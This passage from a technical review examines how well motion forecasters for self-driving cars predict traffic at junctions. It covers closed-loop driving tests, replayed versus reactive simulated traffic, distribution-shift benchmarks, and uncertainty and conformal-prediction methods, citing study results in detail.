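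*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) called this difference between recorded and responsive traffic the *dynamics gap*. The study tested eight forecasters, from a constant-velocity model to the transformer HiVT, in SUMMIT, a simulator in which other road users react. For each forecaster, the self-driving car followed a 50-metre path in 50 scenarios, and the planner controlled only its speed. The driving score combined average speed, smoothness and the share of time spent within a metre of another road user.

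Tran and colleagues trained the forecasters on recordings from the same simulator, so a change of city or sensors couldn't affect the comparison. They then measured each forecaster's average error twice, once on recordings and once while the car was driving on its forecasts. If lower error always went with better driving, the correlation between error and driving score would be −1. Their published figures imply these correlations:

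| Planner | Error on recordings | Error while driving |
|---|---|---|
| RVO (simple, looks only a short time ahead) | about 0 | −0.77 |
| DESPOT (weighs uncertain futures) | +0.65 | −0.51 |

Forecast error measured on recordings did not predict how well the car drove with RVO, and with DESPOT the car appeared to drive better with the less accurate forecasters. Error measured during the drive predicted driving much better. Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77 per cent of the mismatch with RVO and 70 per cent with DESPOT. The same calculation also attributes 70 per cent of the RVO mismatch to scoring one path instead of the best of several, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. With only eight forecasters, a correlation of −0.51 could be due to chance.

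Computing time also mattered, because DESPOT needs many forecasts before each decision and a slow forecaster leaves it less time to compare actions. Tran and colleagues slowed the simulation to give DESPOT more time. The table gives driving scores for five of the forecasters, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
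| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (learned) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (learned) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies similar recorded paths) | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the two simplest forecasts led to the best driving. Most of HiVT's disadvantage disappeared when the planner had 30 times as long to plan. RVO needs only one forecast per step, so its results didn't depend on the time available. These forecasters and graphics cards are several years old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. But a planner that compares many actions still needs fast forecasts.

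### Fifty interactive scenes and two planners

Bouzidi and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with stronger forecasters and real driving logs. They looked for nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user approached a conflict point at nearly the same time:

$$\min_t\,\lvert a_{\text{ego}}(t)-a_{\text{other}}(t)\rvert\le 3\ \text{s},\qquad a=\frac{d}{v}$$

Here $a$ is the time a road user needs to reach the conflict point, $d$ is the distance to that point and $v$ is the speed. A car 20 metres away at 10 m/s would arrive after 2 seconds, and a car 15 metres away at 5 m/s would arrive after 3 seconds, a difference of 1 second. The researchers extracted 50 scenes of 15 seconds each, including junctions, merges, lane changes and pedestrian crossings.

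They tested three transformers (MTR, Wayformer and Autobot), each in full size and in a "Mini" version with fewer parameters. For comparison, they added kinematic forecasts, which extend an agent's current motion and ignore the map, and perfect forecasts, which give the planner the other agents' recorded future motion.

All the learned forecasters were less accurate in the 50 interactive scenes than on ordinary test data. Wayformer's minADE was 0.50 metres on data from its training sources, 0.57 on nuPlan as a whole and 0.87 in these scenes. Most of the increase came with the interactive scenes and the simulated driving rather than the change of dataset.

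The first planner used only each agent's most probable future. It rewarded progress along the route and penalised getting close to the predicted paths. The second was a contingency planner, which prepares plans for several futures that all start with the same movement. It replans with each new forecast and commits to one plan once the other driver's behaviour makes clear which is safe.

The version that Bouzidi and colleagues used finds the corridors where the ego vehicle could drive without hitting the predicted paths, and makes a plan for each one. This takes more computation, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such methods, says real-time planning in dense traffic remains a challenge.

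The next table gives minADE for the best of six paths during the simulation, the nuPlan score, and the share of scenes with an at-fault collision. The kinematic forecasts have two errors, one for constant velocity alone and one for a set of six simple variations.

| Forecasts | minADE | Simple planner: score | Simple planner: collisions | Contingency planner: score | Contingency planner: collisions |
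|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 m | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 10% | 0.836 | 4% |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 m | 0.580 | 14% | 0.805 | 4% |
| Kinematic | 2.93 / 1.52 m | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

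Changing the planner made more difference than changing the forecaster. The contingency planner scored about as well with crude kinematic forecasts (0.748) as the simple planner did with perfect ones (0.746). It also drove more slowly, averaging 8.2 m/s with Wayformer compared with 9.4 m/s for the simple planner.

Even with perfect forecasts, the simple planner caused a collision in six of the 50 scenes, and the contingency planner in one. The contingency planner's corridors may explain this gap, because they exclude the space that other agents will occupy, while the simple planner can accept getting closer to other agents to make more progress. Backup plans for other futures can't explain it, since a perfect forecast contains only one future.

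Accuracy still mattered. Perfect forecasts gave both planners their highest scores, and kinematic forecasts gave the contingency planner its lowest. The contingency planner's score dropped little until the average error reached about 1.3 metres. With kinematic forecasts, the car drove more slowly and less smoothly than with any others, which probably lowered its score. Crashes weren't the main reason for the low score, as the car collided in two scenes with kinematic forecasts and in four with the full-size MTR.

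### Was the smaller model really safer?

MTR-Mini has 86 per cent fewer parameters than MTR (9.3 million against 65.2 million), yet it scored higher with the contingency planner (0.850 against 0.818). Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that larger models may overfit to open-loop benchmarks.

The safety evidence for this is thin, because collision rates of 8 and 2 per cent mean four scenes and one. An at-fault collision sets a scene's score to zero, so those three extra scenes also account for MTR's lower average. If we leave out the scenes with such collisions, MTR averages

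$$\frac{0.818\times 50}{46}\approx 0.889 ,$$

and MTR-Mini averages 0.867. The full version therefore did slightly better whenever it avoided a collision. With the simple planner, the two versions tied on score, and MTR-Mini had more collisions (eight scenes against six). The results support using a smaller forecaster to save computing time, but they don't show that it makes the car safer.

### Forecasts that jump

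Bouzidi and colleagues also measured temporal consistency, which the standard benchmarks leave out, by comparing two successive forecasts for the same future moment:

$$TC=\frac{\lVert \hat y_{\text{new}}-\hat y_{\text{old}}\rVert}{v}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two predicted positions, and $v$ is the agent's current speed. If the predicted position of a car travelling at 5 m/s moves by 10 metres from one forecast to the next, the value is 2 seconds. Lower values mean steadier forecasts.

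Autobot and Autobot-Mini had by far the worst values, 5.46 and 6.13, and the lowest scores with the simple planner. The other learned models had values between 2.6 and 3.2. When two futures are almost equally probable, a small change in the input can reverse their ranking. A planner that follows only the most probable future may then brake, accelerate and brake again. A contingency planner plans for both futures, so a change in ranking affects it less.

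This explanation is plausible, but the data can't isolate it because the two Autobot models were also the least accurate of the learned forecasters and the worst on minNLL. In the earlier study, Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between temporal consistency and driving with either of their planners. A steady forecast can also be wrong. Kinematic forecasts were the steadiest in the 50 scenes, at about 1, but led to the most collisions with the simple planner.

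The measure is also harder to interpret at junctions. It divides by speed, so a 2-metre jump for a car creeping at 0.5 m/s counts as much as a 40-metre jump for one driving at 10 m/s. A forecast should change when a driver starts to brake, so Hugenholtz and colleagues treat a single change in the predicted order of passing as a correction, not an inconsistency.

### When does accuracy pay off?

Da and colleagues ran the forecasters MTR, Autobot and Wayformer with the same planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenes. For each forecaster, the car tended to drive better in scenes where the average forecast error was larger, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.40.

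The comparison was between scenes, so it doesn't show that a worse forecaster makes a car drive better. In fast, free-flowing traffic, forecasts miss by more metres, but the car also makes good progress. The separate results fit this explanation, since error correlated at about 0.3 with efficiency and hardly at all with collisions. Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards varied forecasts in critical scenes and accurate ones in simple scenes. Its correlation with driving performance was in the expected direction but weak, at 0.18 to 0.27.

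Accuracy is a better guide to safe driving when researchers compare versions of a single design. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that training a model with more computing power reduced both its open-loop error and its closed-loop failures. Both followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cut the failures by about the same proportion. However, the researchers used the forecasting model itself to drive, so the result doesn't show how much a separate planner gains from better forecasts of other cars. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures does not hold across different architectures.

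Even perfect open-loop results don't guarantee good driving at a junction. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) tested a model in two unprotected junction cases. In the open-loop test, the model always produced a path to its goal. When the simulated car had to replan as it drove, it completed only 76 per cent of the route going straight on and 45 per cent when turning right, because small deviations accumulated and took the car into situations the open-loop test didn't include.

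A planner also has to use the forecasts it receives. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) found that even perfect forecasts didn't improve the plans of systems that combine prediction and planning, in either ordinary or highly interactive scenes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered the forecasts of nearby vehicles inside three driving models, and the planned path changed in 61 to 64 per cent of cases. So forecasts influence such systems, but a better forecast may not change the plan.

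### Replayed and reactive traffic

Bouzidi and colleagues had the other agents replay their recorded movements so that every forecaster faced identical traffic, but this left the dynamics gap in their test. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but also replays recorded traffic for testing, because errors in the simulated drivers would otherwise affect the test results.

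Replay becomes unrealistic as soon as the ego vehicle deviates from the recording. *TreeIRL* (2025) gives the example of a car that drives slightly slower than the original and is hit from behind by a replayed car that doesn't brake. In a left turn, a replayed oncoming car may slow down for a turning vehicle that isn't there, or drive into one that set off a second later than in the recording. Replay therefore can't test whether two drivers would have settled who goes first.

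*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly replay can fail. It used 2,636 selected nuPlan scenes in which a planner had given the ego vehicle a feasible path that differed from the recording and forced others to react. Replayed traffic collided with the ego vehicle in 83 per cent of these scenes. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary scenes, because Zhang and colleagues chose the paths to create conflicts.

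They then replaced the recordings with learned models of the other drivers. The first column of results gives the average number of agents per scene that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault. The second gives the same average from a conventional realism test, in which the model also controls the ego vehicle.

| Simulated traffic | Ego vehicle departs from the recording | Model also controls the ego vehicle |
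|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.98 | not tested |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| MTR | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Learned driver models reacted far better than recorded traffic. But SMART and TrajTok, which had hardly any collisions when they controlled every road user, had more than ten times as many when the ego vehicle did something they hadn't planned. Even in reactive traffic, a simulated crash may therefore be caused by the learned driver model rather than the ego vehicle.

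nuPlan's built-in alternative to replay is a rule-based driver that follows the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed to what is ahead. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the simulator, says that its developers left pedestrians and cyclists non-reactive because their behaviour is hard to model. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the rule-based drivers nearest in behaviour to a conflict with learned ones and retested existing planners. On a set of difficult scenes, the ranking changed (scores out of 100):

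| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human driving | 68.8 | 85.9 |

In one junction scene, the rule-based driver kept to its lane centre and cut into the ego vehicle's path, while the learned driver adjusted its turn to avoid a conflict. The low score for recorded human driving also suggests that the rule-based traffic is unrealistic. However, the learned traffic may be biased towards planners that imitate recorded drivers, because Peng and colleagues trained it to imitate those drivers and let the less relevant agents replay their recordings.

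This study compared planners, not forecasters. But changing the traffic model shifted some scores by 7 to 13 points and reversed their order, so the 3-point gap between MTR and MTR-Mini might also disappear or reverse under a different traffic model.

### Forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's plan

If a planner does not account for other road users responding to the ego vehicle, it may find no safe gap in dense traffic and wait indefinitely. Researchers call this the *frozen robot problem*. An *ego-conditioned* forecast, the kind of conditional forecast described earlier, addresses it by taking the ego vehicle's plan into account.

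A planner can obtain one from an ordinary joint forecast by giving more weight to the futures in which the ego vehicle does roughly what the planner is considering. Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, uses this rule:

$$\tilde p_m(c)\propto p_m\,e^{-d(c,x_m)/\tau}$$

Here $p_m$ is the original probability of future $m$, $x_m$ is the ego vehicle's path in that future, $c$ is the path being considered, and $d$ is the average distance between the two paths. The setting $\tau$ determines how closely the paths have to match.

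Suppose a forecast contains two equally probable futures, one in which the ego vehicle turns and the oncoming car yields, and one in which the ego vehicle waits and the car drives on. The planner considers turning, along a path that matches the first future exactly and is on average 8 metres from the second. With $\tau=4$ metres, the probability that the other car yields rises from 0.5 to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-8/4}}\approx 0.88 ,$$

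and with $\tau=1$ metre it is almost 1.

Wang tested whether this link between the ego vehicle's path and everyone else's affects the planner's decisions. He paired every ego path in each learned forecast with every traffic future in that forecast, which removed the link but left the marginal scores for individual agents unchanged. On 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenes, the planner chose a different path in 3.0 per cent of cases with $\tau=4$ metres and 8.1 per cent with $\tau=1$ metre, so two forecasts with identical marginal scores can lead to different driving. Neither the original nor the re-paired forecasts led to reliably better paths when Wang compared the chosen paths with the recorded traffic, which couldn't react to them.

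The rule can also get cause and effect backwards, because the recorded driver may have turned only after the oncoming car slowed. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes more generally that conditioning a forecast on an action doesn't by itself show how others would respond to an action nobody took.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, August 2026) tests ego-conditioned forecasts in reactive traffic. The planner generates many possible movements for the ego vehicle and groups similar ones. For each group, the forecaster SMART predicts several reactions by the other agents, step by step. The planner estimates the risk of collision, favours the movements with the lowest penalty, carries out the first step and starts again.

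This can make the car probe other drivers' intentions. If it edges forward, an oncoming driver may slow down or keep going, and either response makes the next forecast more certain. Mustafa and colleagues compared the full method with four simpler versions that used the same forecaster and the same type of planner. Each version made 20 unprotected left turns across dense traffic, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

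| How the version forecasts other agents | Collisions in 20 runs | Deadlocks in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method: several reactions to each possible movement, with changing probabilities | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary forecast, independent of the ego vehicle's plan | 1 | 3 |
| Conditioned only on the previous plan | 1 | 2 |
| Only the likeliest reaction to each possible movement | 2 | 4 |
| Several reactions, with fixed probabilities | 2 | 6 |

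The full method did best, but with 20 runs per method, one run changes each rate by 5 percentage points. A planner that collided in one in ten such turns would still have about a one in eight chance of completing all 20 without a collision. Conditioning alone brought no clear benefit, since two of the three simpler conditioned versions had more collisions and deadlocks than the ordinary forecast.

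In a second test, merging from an on-ramp, the car again had no collisions in 20 runs with the full method and two with the ordinary forecast. The simpler conditioned versions did worse than the ordinary forecast, with three, four and five collisions, which Mustafa and colleagues attribute to overconfident forecasts that the approaching car would yield. In a third test, merging into an adjacent lane, the car completed 75 per cent of its merges with the full method and 37.5 per cent with the ordinary forecast. Those percentages fit 16 runs, not the 20 that the paper states.

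The simulated drivers followed a rule-based model in which the researchers set how cooperative each driver was. Edging forward worked on these drivers, but a real driver may not notice or may speed up to close the gap. The on-ramp collisions suggest that developers should test ego-conditioned forecasts above all against drivers who don't yield.

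## Do forecasts stay reliable at junctions and in traffic unlike the training data?

A forecaster trained mostly on drivers who give way may predict badly for drivers who don't. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the traffic in a model's training data and the traffic on the road where it is used. Randomly splitting one set of recordings into training and test scenes can't reveal the problem, because the test scenes then closely resemble the training scenes.

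### Making a test set different on purpose

Researchers can create a distribution shift without collecting new data. They score every scene for some property, such as the number of cars in it, and keep the highest-scoring scenes out of the training set. The same sensors recorded both groups, so differences in equipment can't explain a rise in error. However, the held-out scenes may be harder to predict as well as less like the training scenes.

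For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people mark the road users that influenced the self-driving car in each Waymo recording. On average, they marked only 13 per cent. Deleting all the others should not affect the forecast of the car's own path, but it changed the forecast's minADE by 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, depending on the model, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. The models may have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of parked cars in a distant car park, or inferred where the road was from other vehicles instead of the map.

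*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes by how dangerous they were, or would have been if a driver had failed to react, and held out the 20 per cent with the highest scores. MTR's final error was 1.59 metres in both groups, but the average number of collisions per predicted path rose from 0.044 to 0.100 in the held-out scenes. The scenes themselves explain part of this rise, since the average for recorded paths also rose, from 0.005 to 0.017.

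### Three ways to split 45,000 scenes

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) combines these ideas. It splits about 45,000 Waymo scenarios in four ways, each time using 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent for testing. One split is random. The other three hold out, respectively, scenes with many irrelevant agents, scenes of high safety relevance to the ego vehicle, and scenes with unusual road layouts.

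They trained four transformers (Autobot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a reduced MTR) and a "naive" model that receives neither the map nor the other agents' tracks. The next table shows how much worse or better the models did on the test scenes than on the validation scenes, which resemble the training data. Each figure is the average of the five models' percentage changes. A collision means a predicted path came within 0.25 metres of another agent's recorded path.

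| Held-out scenes | minFDE | minADE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +0.6% | +0.4% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant agents | +21.1% | +23.8% | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| High safety relevance | +10.9% | +13.6% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | +12.7% | +8.5% | −5.4% |

In the test based on scenes with many irrelevant agents, the forecasts missed by more metres but had fewer collisions, probably because the models trained on ordinary traffic and were tested on scenes with much of the traffic removed. Navarro and colleagues used the human labels from *Causal Agents* to find the 15 per cent of scenes with the most irrelevant agents, and then deleted those agents from the test scenes.

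The 22 per cent fall in collisions doesn't show that the forecasts became safer. Displacement error compares a forecast with the agent's own recorded path, but the collision rate compares it with other agents' paths. The collision rate can therefore fall when there are fewer cars to hit, even if the forecasts get worse. For example, if a predicted path has a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting each of 20 other cars, the total chance is about 6 per cent. If only 8 cars remain after the deletion, and a less accurate forecast has a 0.45 per cent chance of hitting each one, the total falls to about 3.6 per cent, although the forecast is 50 per cent more likely to hit any particular car.

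In the scenes of high safety relevance, by contrast, where several agents' paths cross the ego vehicle's, the miss rate hardly changed but collisions rose by 26 per cent. A developer who looked only at the miss rate would have overlooked this increase. When other cars are close, even a small forecast error can make the predicted path collide with one of them.

To find unusual road layouts, Navarro and colleagues turned each map into a graph, grouped similar graphs and held out the groups least like the rest. The held-out layouts were simpler than the training layouts, mostly straight corridors with few crossings. The naive model's final error fell by 5 per cent on them, while the four transformers' errors rose by 8 to 37 per cent. So the straight roads weren't harder in themselves, and the transformers seem to have applied patterns learned from more complicated layouts. The result is weak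 evidence about unfamiliar junctions, because the complicated junctions were mostly in the training set.

None of the three splits fully separates the effect of a scene being unfamiliar from the effect of it being difficult. That would require a second model, trained on all kinds of scenes and tested on the same held-out scenes.

### Quality and stability scores

Navarro and colleagues also combine five error measures (the four in the table and Brier-minFDE) into two scores. Both use the same formula:

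$$r=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{familiar}}}{m_{\text{familiar}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{held out}}}{m_{\text{held out}}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's error and $m^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's error, so a score above 1 means the model has the lower error. The reference is the naive model for *quality* and the same forecaster trained and tested on the random split for *stability*. Each cell gives figures for irrelevant agents, safety relevance and road layouts, in that order.

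| Model | Quality | Mean | Stability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 3.10 / 3.26 / 2.02 | 2.80 | 0.92 / 1.03 / 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Autobot | 2.46 / 2.29 / 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.82 / 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.51 / 2.36 / 1.84 | 2.24 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.85 / 1.98 / 1.46 | 1.76 | 0.92 / 1.02 / 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 1.19 | 1.03 |

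The naive model is the most stable because it has little accuracy to lose. Stability is therefore useful only alongside quality.

The quality score can hide a safety problem because it averages distance and collision measures. On the safety-relevance split, Wayformer's overall score is 3.26, but it scores about 5.0 for minFDE alone and only 0.87 for collisions. Its predicted paths ran into other cars more often than those of a model with no information about other cars.

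Small differences in stability don't mean much. The naive model's minFDE was about 8 metres on both parts of the road-layout split, compared with nearly 11 metres on both parts of the random split. The two splits divide the same scenes, so easier scenes can't explain the lower errors on both parts. Chance differences between training runs might explain them, because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split. This problem affects the percentage changes in the first table less, because they compare each trained model with itself.

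Autobot's scores also need caution. On the safety-relevant test scenes, its minADE (3.58 metres) was higher than its minFDE (3.35 metres), even though forecasts normally get worse towards the end. It also had by far the lowest collision rates of the five models on most splits. Its paths may differ in some way from those of the other models, or they may have been scored differently.

### From one junction to another

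Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how well forecasters trained in one country work in another, which re-splitting one dataset can't show. Their paper, *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, uses recordings of six junctions: one in Tianjin, China, four in the United States and one in Bulgaria. They trained a separate copy of the forecaster GRIP++ on each junction and tested every copy on all six. GRIP++ predicts a single three-second path for each road user.

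For each junction, they trained five copies of GRIP++ that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The forecast of this group, called an *ensemble*, is the average of the five predicted paths, and the spread between them is used as a measure of uncertainty.

At the Tianjin junction, a single model trained there had an average error of 0.41 metres, while single models trained at the other junctions had average errors 95 to 265 per cent higher, up to about 1.5 metres. The ensemble reduced the average error to 0.39 metres with local training and to about 1.25 metres for the worst of the other training junctions. The spread between its models also grew as the error rose, so it could serve as a warning sign.

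Training on one junction is an extreme case, and the datasets differ in more than their traffic. The models trained on the Bulgarian data did worst overall, but that dataset was smaller and came from a roadside camera, which may have added noise. The study shows that a forecasting model can fail badly at a new junction, but it doesn't measure how much worse a model trained on thousands of junctions would do at a new one.

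In the Tianjin data, errors were higher when vehicles were just before the first crosswalk, on it or inside the junction than when they were approaching or leaving the junction. Errors were also higher for vehicles that were turning and for those that ran a red or yellow light. Error was strongly related to the vehicle's own speed and acceleration but had little relation to the number of road users nearby.

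Later work includes benchmarks such as *ControlledShifts*, which measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses in traffic unlike its training data, and studies of how to detect an unreliable forecast while the car is driving. Such a check could help in cases like Zoox's, where the forecast was confident but wrong.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble can separate two kinds of uncertainty. A driver may really be undecided, or the models may not know what to expect. Write $p_k$ for the probabilities that model $k$ gives to each manoeuvre and $H$ for their entropy, which is zero when a model is certain:

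$$\text{disagreement}=H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. If all five models assign a probability of 0.5 to turning left and 0.5 to going straight, the total uncertainty is 0.69 but the disagreement is zero. If three models assign a probability of 1 to going straight and two assign a probability of 1 to turning left, the total is 0.67 and all of it is disagreement.

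Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*. They trained five models on data from the Tianjin junction to predict whether a road user would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. Random scores would give 50 per cent.

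| | Tianjin | Bulgaria | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| AUROC of disagreement | 86% | 86% | 75% |
| AUROC of total uncertainty | 91% | 91% | 79% |

Disagreement rose at both unfamiliar junctions, as it should. But disagreement identified wrong predictions less well than total uncertainty did, because a model can also be wrong about a driver who was undecided. Both scores were less reliable at the American junction, where the models also made more mistakes.

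How well the method works also depends on the forecaster. In a separate test on nuScenes, the researchers discarded the most uncertain forecasts first and measured the error of the rest. For the forecaster Trajectron++, this achieved at least 68 per cent of the improvement that a perfect ordering would have brought, but for another forecaster, PGP, it achieved at most 39 per cent.

Using an ensemble to detect prediction failures assumes that its models disagree when they are wrong. Models trained on the same traffic can make the same mistake, so there is no guarantee of how often an ensemble will detect a failure. If oncoming drivers in the recordings nearly always slowed for a turning car, all the models may confidently predict that the next driver will slow too.

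### Learning to predict the error

A second network can learn to estimate a forecaster's error. In *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Li and Wang (2023) trained a forecaster and froze it. They then trained a small second network on the forecaster's internal features and predicted paths, with the actual error at each future moment as the target. This network can estimate, for example, that a forecast is likely to be 3 metres off.

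Sorting forecasts by the estimated error achieved 92 per cent of the possible improvement in average error in Tianjin, compared with 89 per cent for an ensemble. In Bulgaria, the figures dropped to 76 and 74 per cent. The main advantage over the ensemble was speed, at 11 milliseconds per frame compared with 37.

This method also has no guarantee. It assumes that future errors will resemble those in the training data, so it is weaker at a new junction, where it is most needed. If a driver reacts to the ego vehicle in a way not found in the recordings, both the forecast and the error estimate can be wrong.

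### Forecasting the past

A car can't measure a forecast's error until the predicted time has passed. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, CVPR 2026) gets around this by splitting the agent's recorded past in two. An added decoder predicts the second half from the first, and the car can check that prediction immediately.

The size of the error turned out to be a poor warning sign. De Vita and colleagues instead calculate its *gradient*, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the agent's actual motion:

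$$S=\lVert\nabla_{h}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the second half, and $h$ is the input to the decoder's last layer. A large $S$ should mean unfamiliar motion. The calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds and leaves the original forecaster unchanged.

The test scenes in the Shifts dataset include two new cities as well as rain, sleet and snow. On this dataset, the gradient distinguished familiar from unfamiliar scenes with an AUROC of 71.0 per cent, compared with 51 to 57 per cent for earlier methods and 51 per cent for the error itself.

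An AUROC of 71 per cent is still low for a warning system. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that gave false alarms in 5 per cent of familiar scenes would catch only about 19 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

The result was much better at a simulated junction. One second before impact, the gradient separated 1,000 drives that ended in a collision from 1,000 safe ones with an AUROC of 96.1 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for the best alternative. But this test measured detection of a simulated driving policy's crashes, not of bad forecasts of another car. One second is also short notice, because a car travelling at 12.5 m/s needs about 11 of the remaining 12.5 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard at once.

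Unfamiliar motion does not always produce larger gradients. When De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres from the Argoverse training data, the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, so a fixed alarm threshold would flag the wrong scenes. The researchers suspect that training had not settled properly. The method also uses only motion that has already happened, so it gives no warning if a driver approaches normally and then reacts unusually to the ego vehicle.

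### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin around each forecast that is guaranteed to contain the real outcome with a chosen probability. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) describe how this works for a vehicle surrounded by others that react to it.

The developer records $K$ separate interactions, notes the largest forecast error $U_i$ in each and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate $\epsilon$, the margin $\hat q$ is the error at position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, and

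$$P(U_{\text{new}}\le \hat q)\ge 1-\epsilon .$$

With 99 interactions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 metres, the planner stays at least 2.4 metres away from each predicted position. A 99 per cent guarantee needs at least 99 interactions, because the formula gives an infinite margin for any smaller number.

The guarantee holds for any forecaster, however bad, because a poor one gets a wider margin. But it is an average over all possible sets of recordings, and with one particular set of 99, the true coverage could by chance be closer to 85 than 90 per cent. Like an average error, overall coverage can also hide poor results in hard cases. If 90 per cent of interactions are easy, a margin that covers 95 per cent of those and only 45 per cent of the hard ones still has an overall coverage of 90 per cent.

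The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the new interaction must come from the same source as the recorded ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together. A new city can break this assumption. Suppose the forecast errors along and across the road follow bell curves of equal width. If both widths double at a new junction, a margin that used to cover 90 per cent of outcomes would cover only 44 per cent. Probabilities that were *calibrated* (matched to how often events happen) in one city may also be wrong in another where drivers accept shorter gaps.

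Interaction can break the assumption even at the same junction. Suppose the developer records the 99 interactions while the ego vehicle edges forward and oncoming drivers slow down. The new 2.4-metre margin then makes the ego vehicle hang back, so oncoming drivers keep their speed or hesitate. Their behaviour no longer matches the recordings, so the margin loses its guarantee as soon as the planner uses it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the new behaviour requires new recordings, which then change the behaviour again.

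Binny and Dixit's remedy is to repeat the process until the margin stops changing. Each time, the car drives with the new margin, and the developer records how others respond and recalculates the margin. This works if each adjustment leads to a smaller one. If a 1-metre change in the margin alters traffic enough to change the next margin by 0.5 metres, the following changes are 0.25 and 0.125 metres, and the process settles. If it changes the next margin by 1.2 metres, the process may not settle.

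Binny and Dixit therefore have to assume that behaviour changes smoothly with the margin. At a junction, however, a few extra centimetres can make the ego vehicle wait instead of go, which reverses the order of passing and changes what every other driver does next. They tested the method only in simulations with two or three agents, where it improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. To collect the recordings for better margins on a real road, the car would also have to drive with margins that aren't yet valid.

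## What should a junction test measure, and how many cases does it need?

Displacement errors don't show whether a predicted car stops at a red light or runs it. A tester can count events such as red-light crossings and near misses in predicted traffic, as traffic engineers do in real traffic. The worst events are rare, so a low count means little unless the test includes many cases.

### Measures tied to the junction

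Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics*, proposed four counts for learned models of junction traffic.

| Measure | What counts as an event |
|---|---|
| Red-light crossing | A vehicle crosses the stop line while its signal is red |
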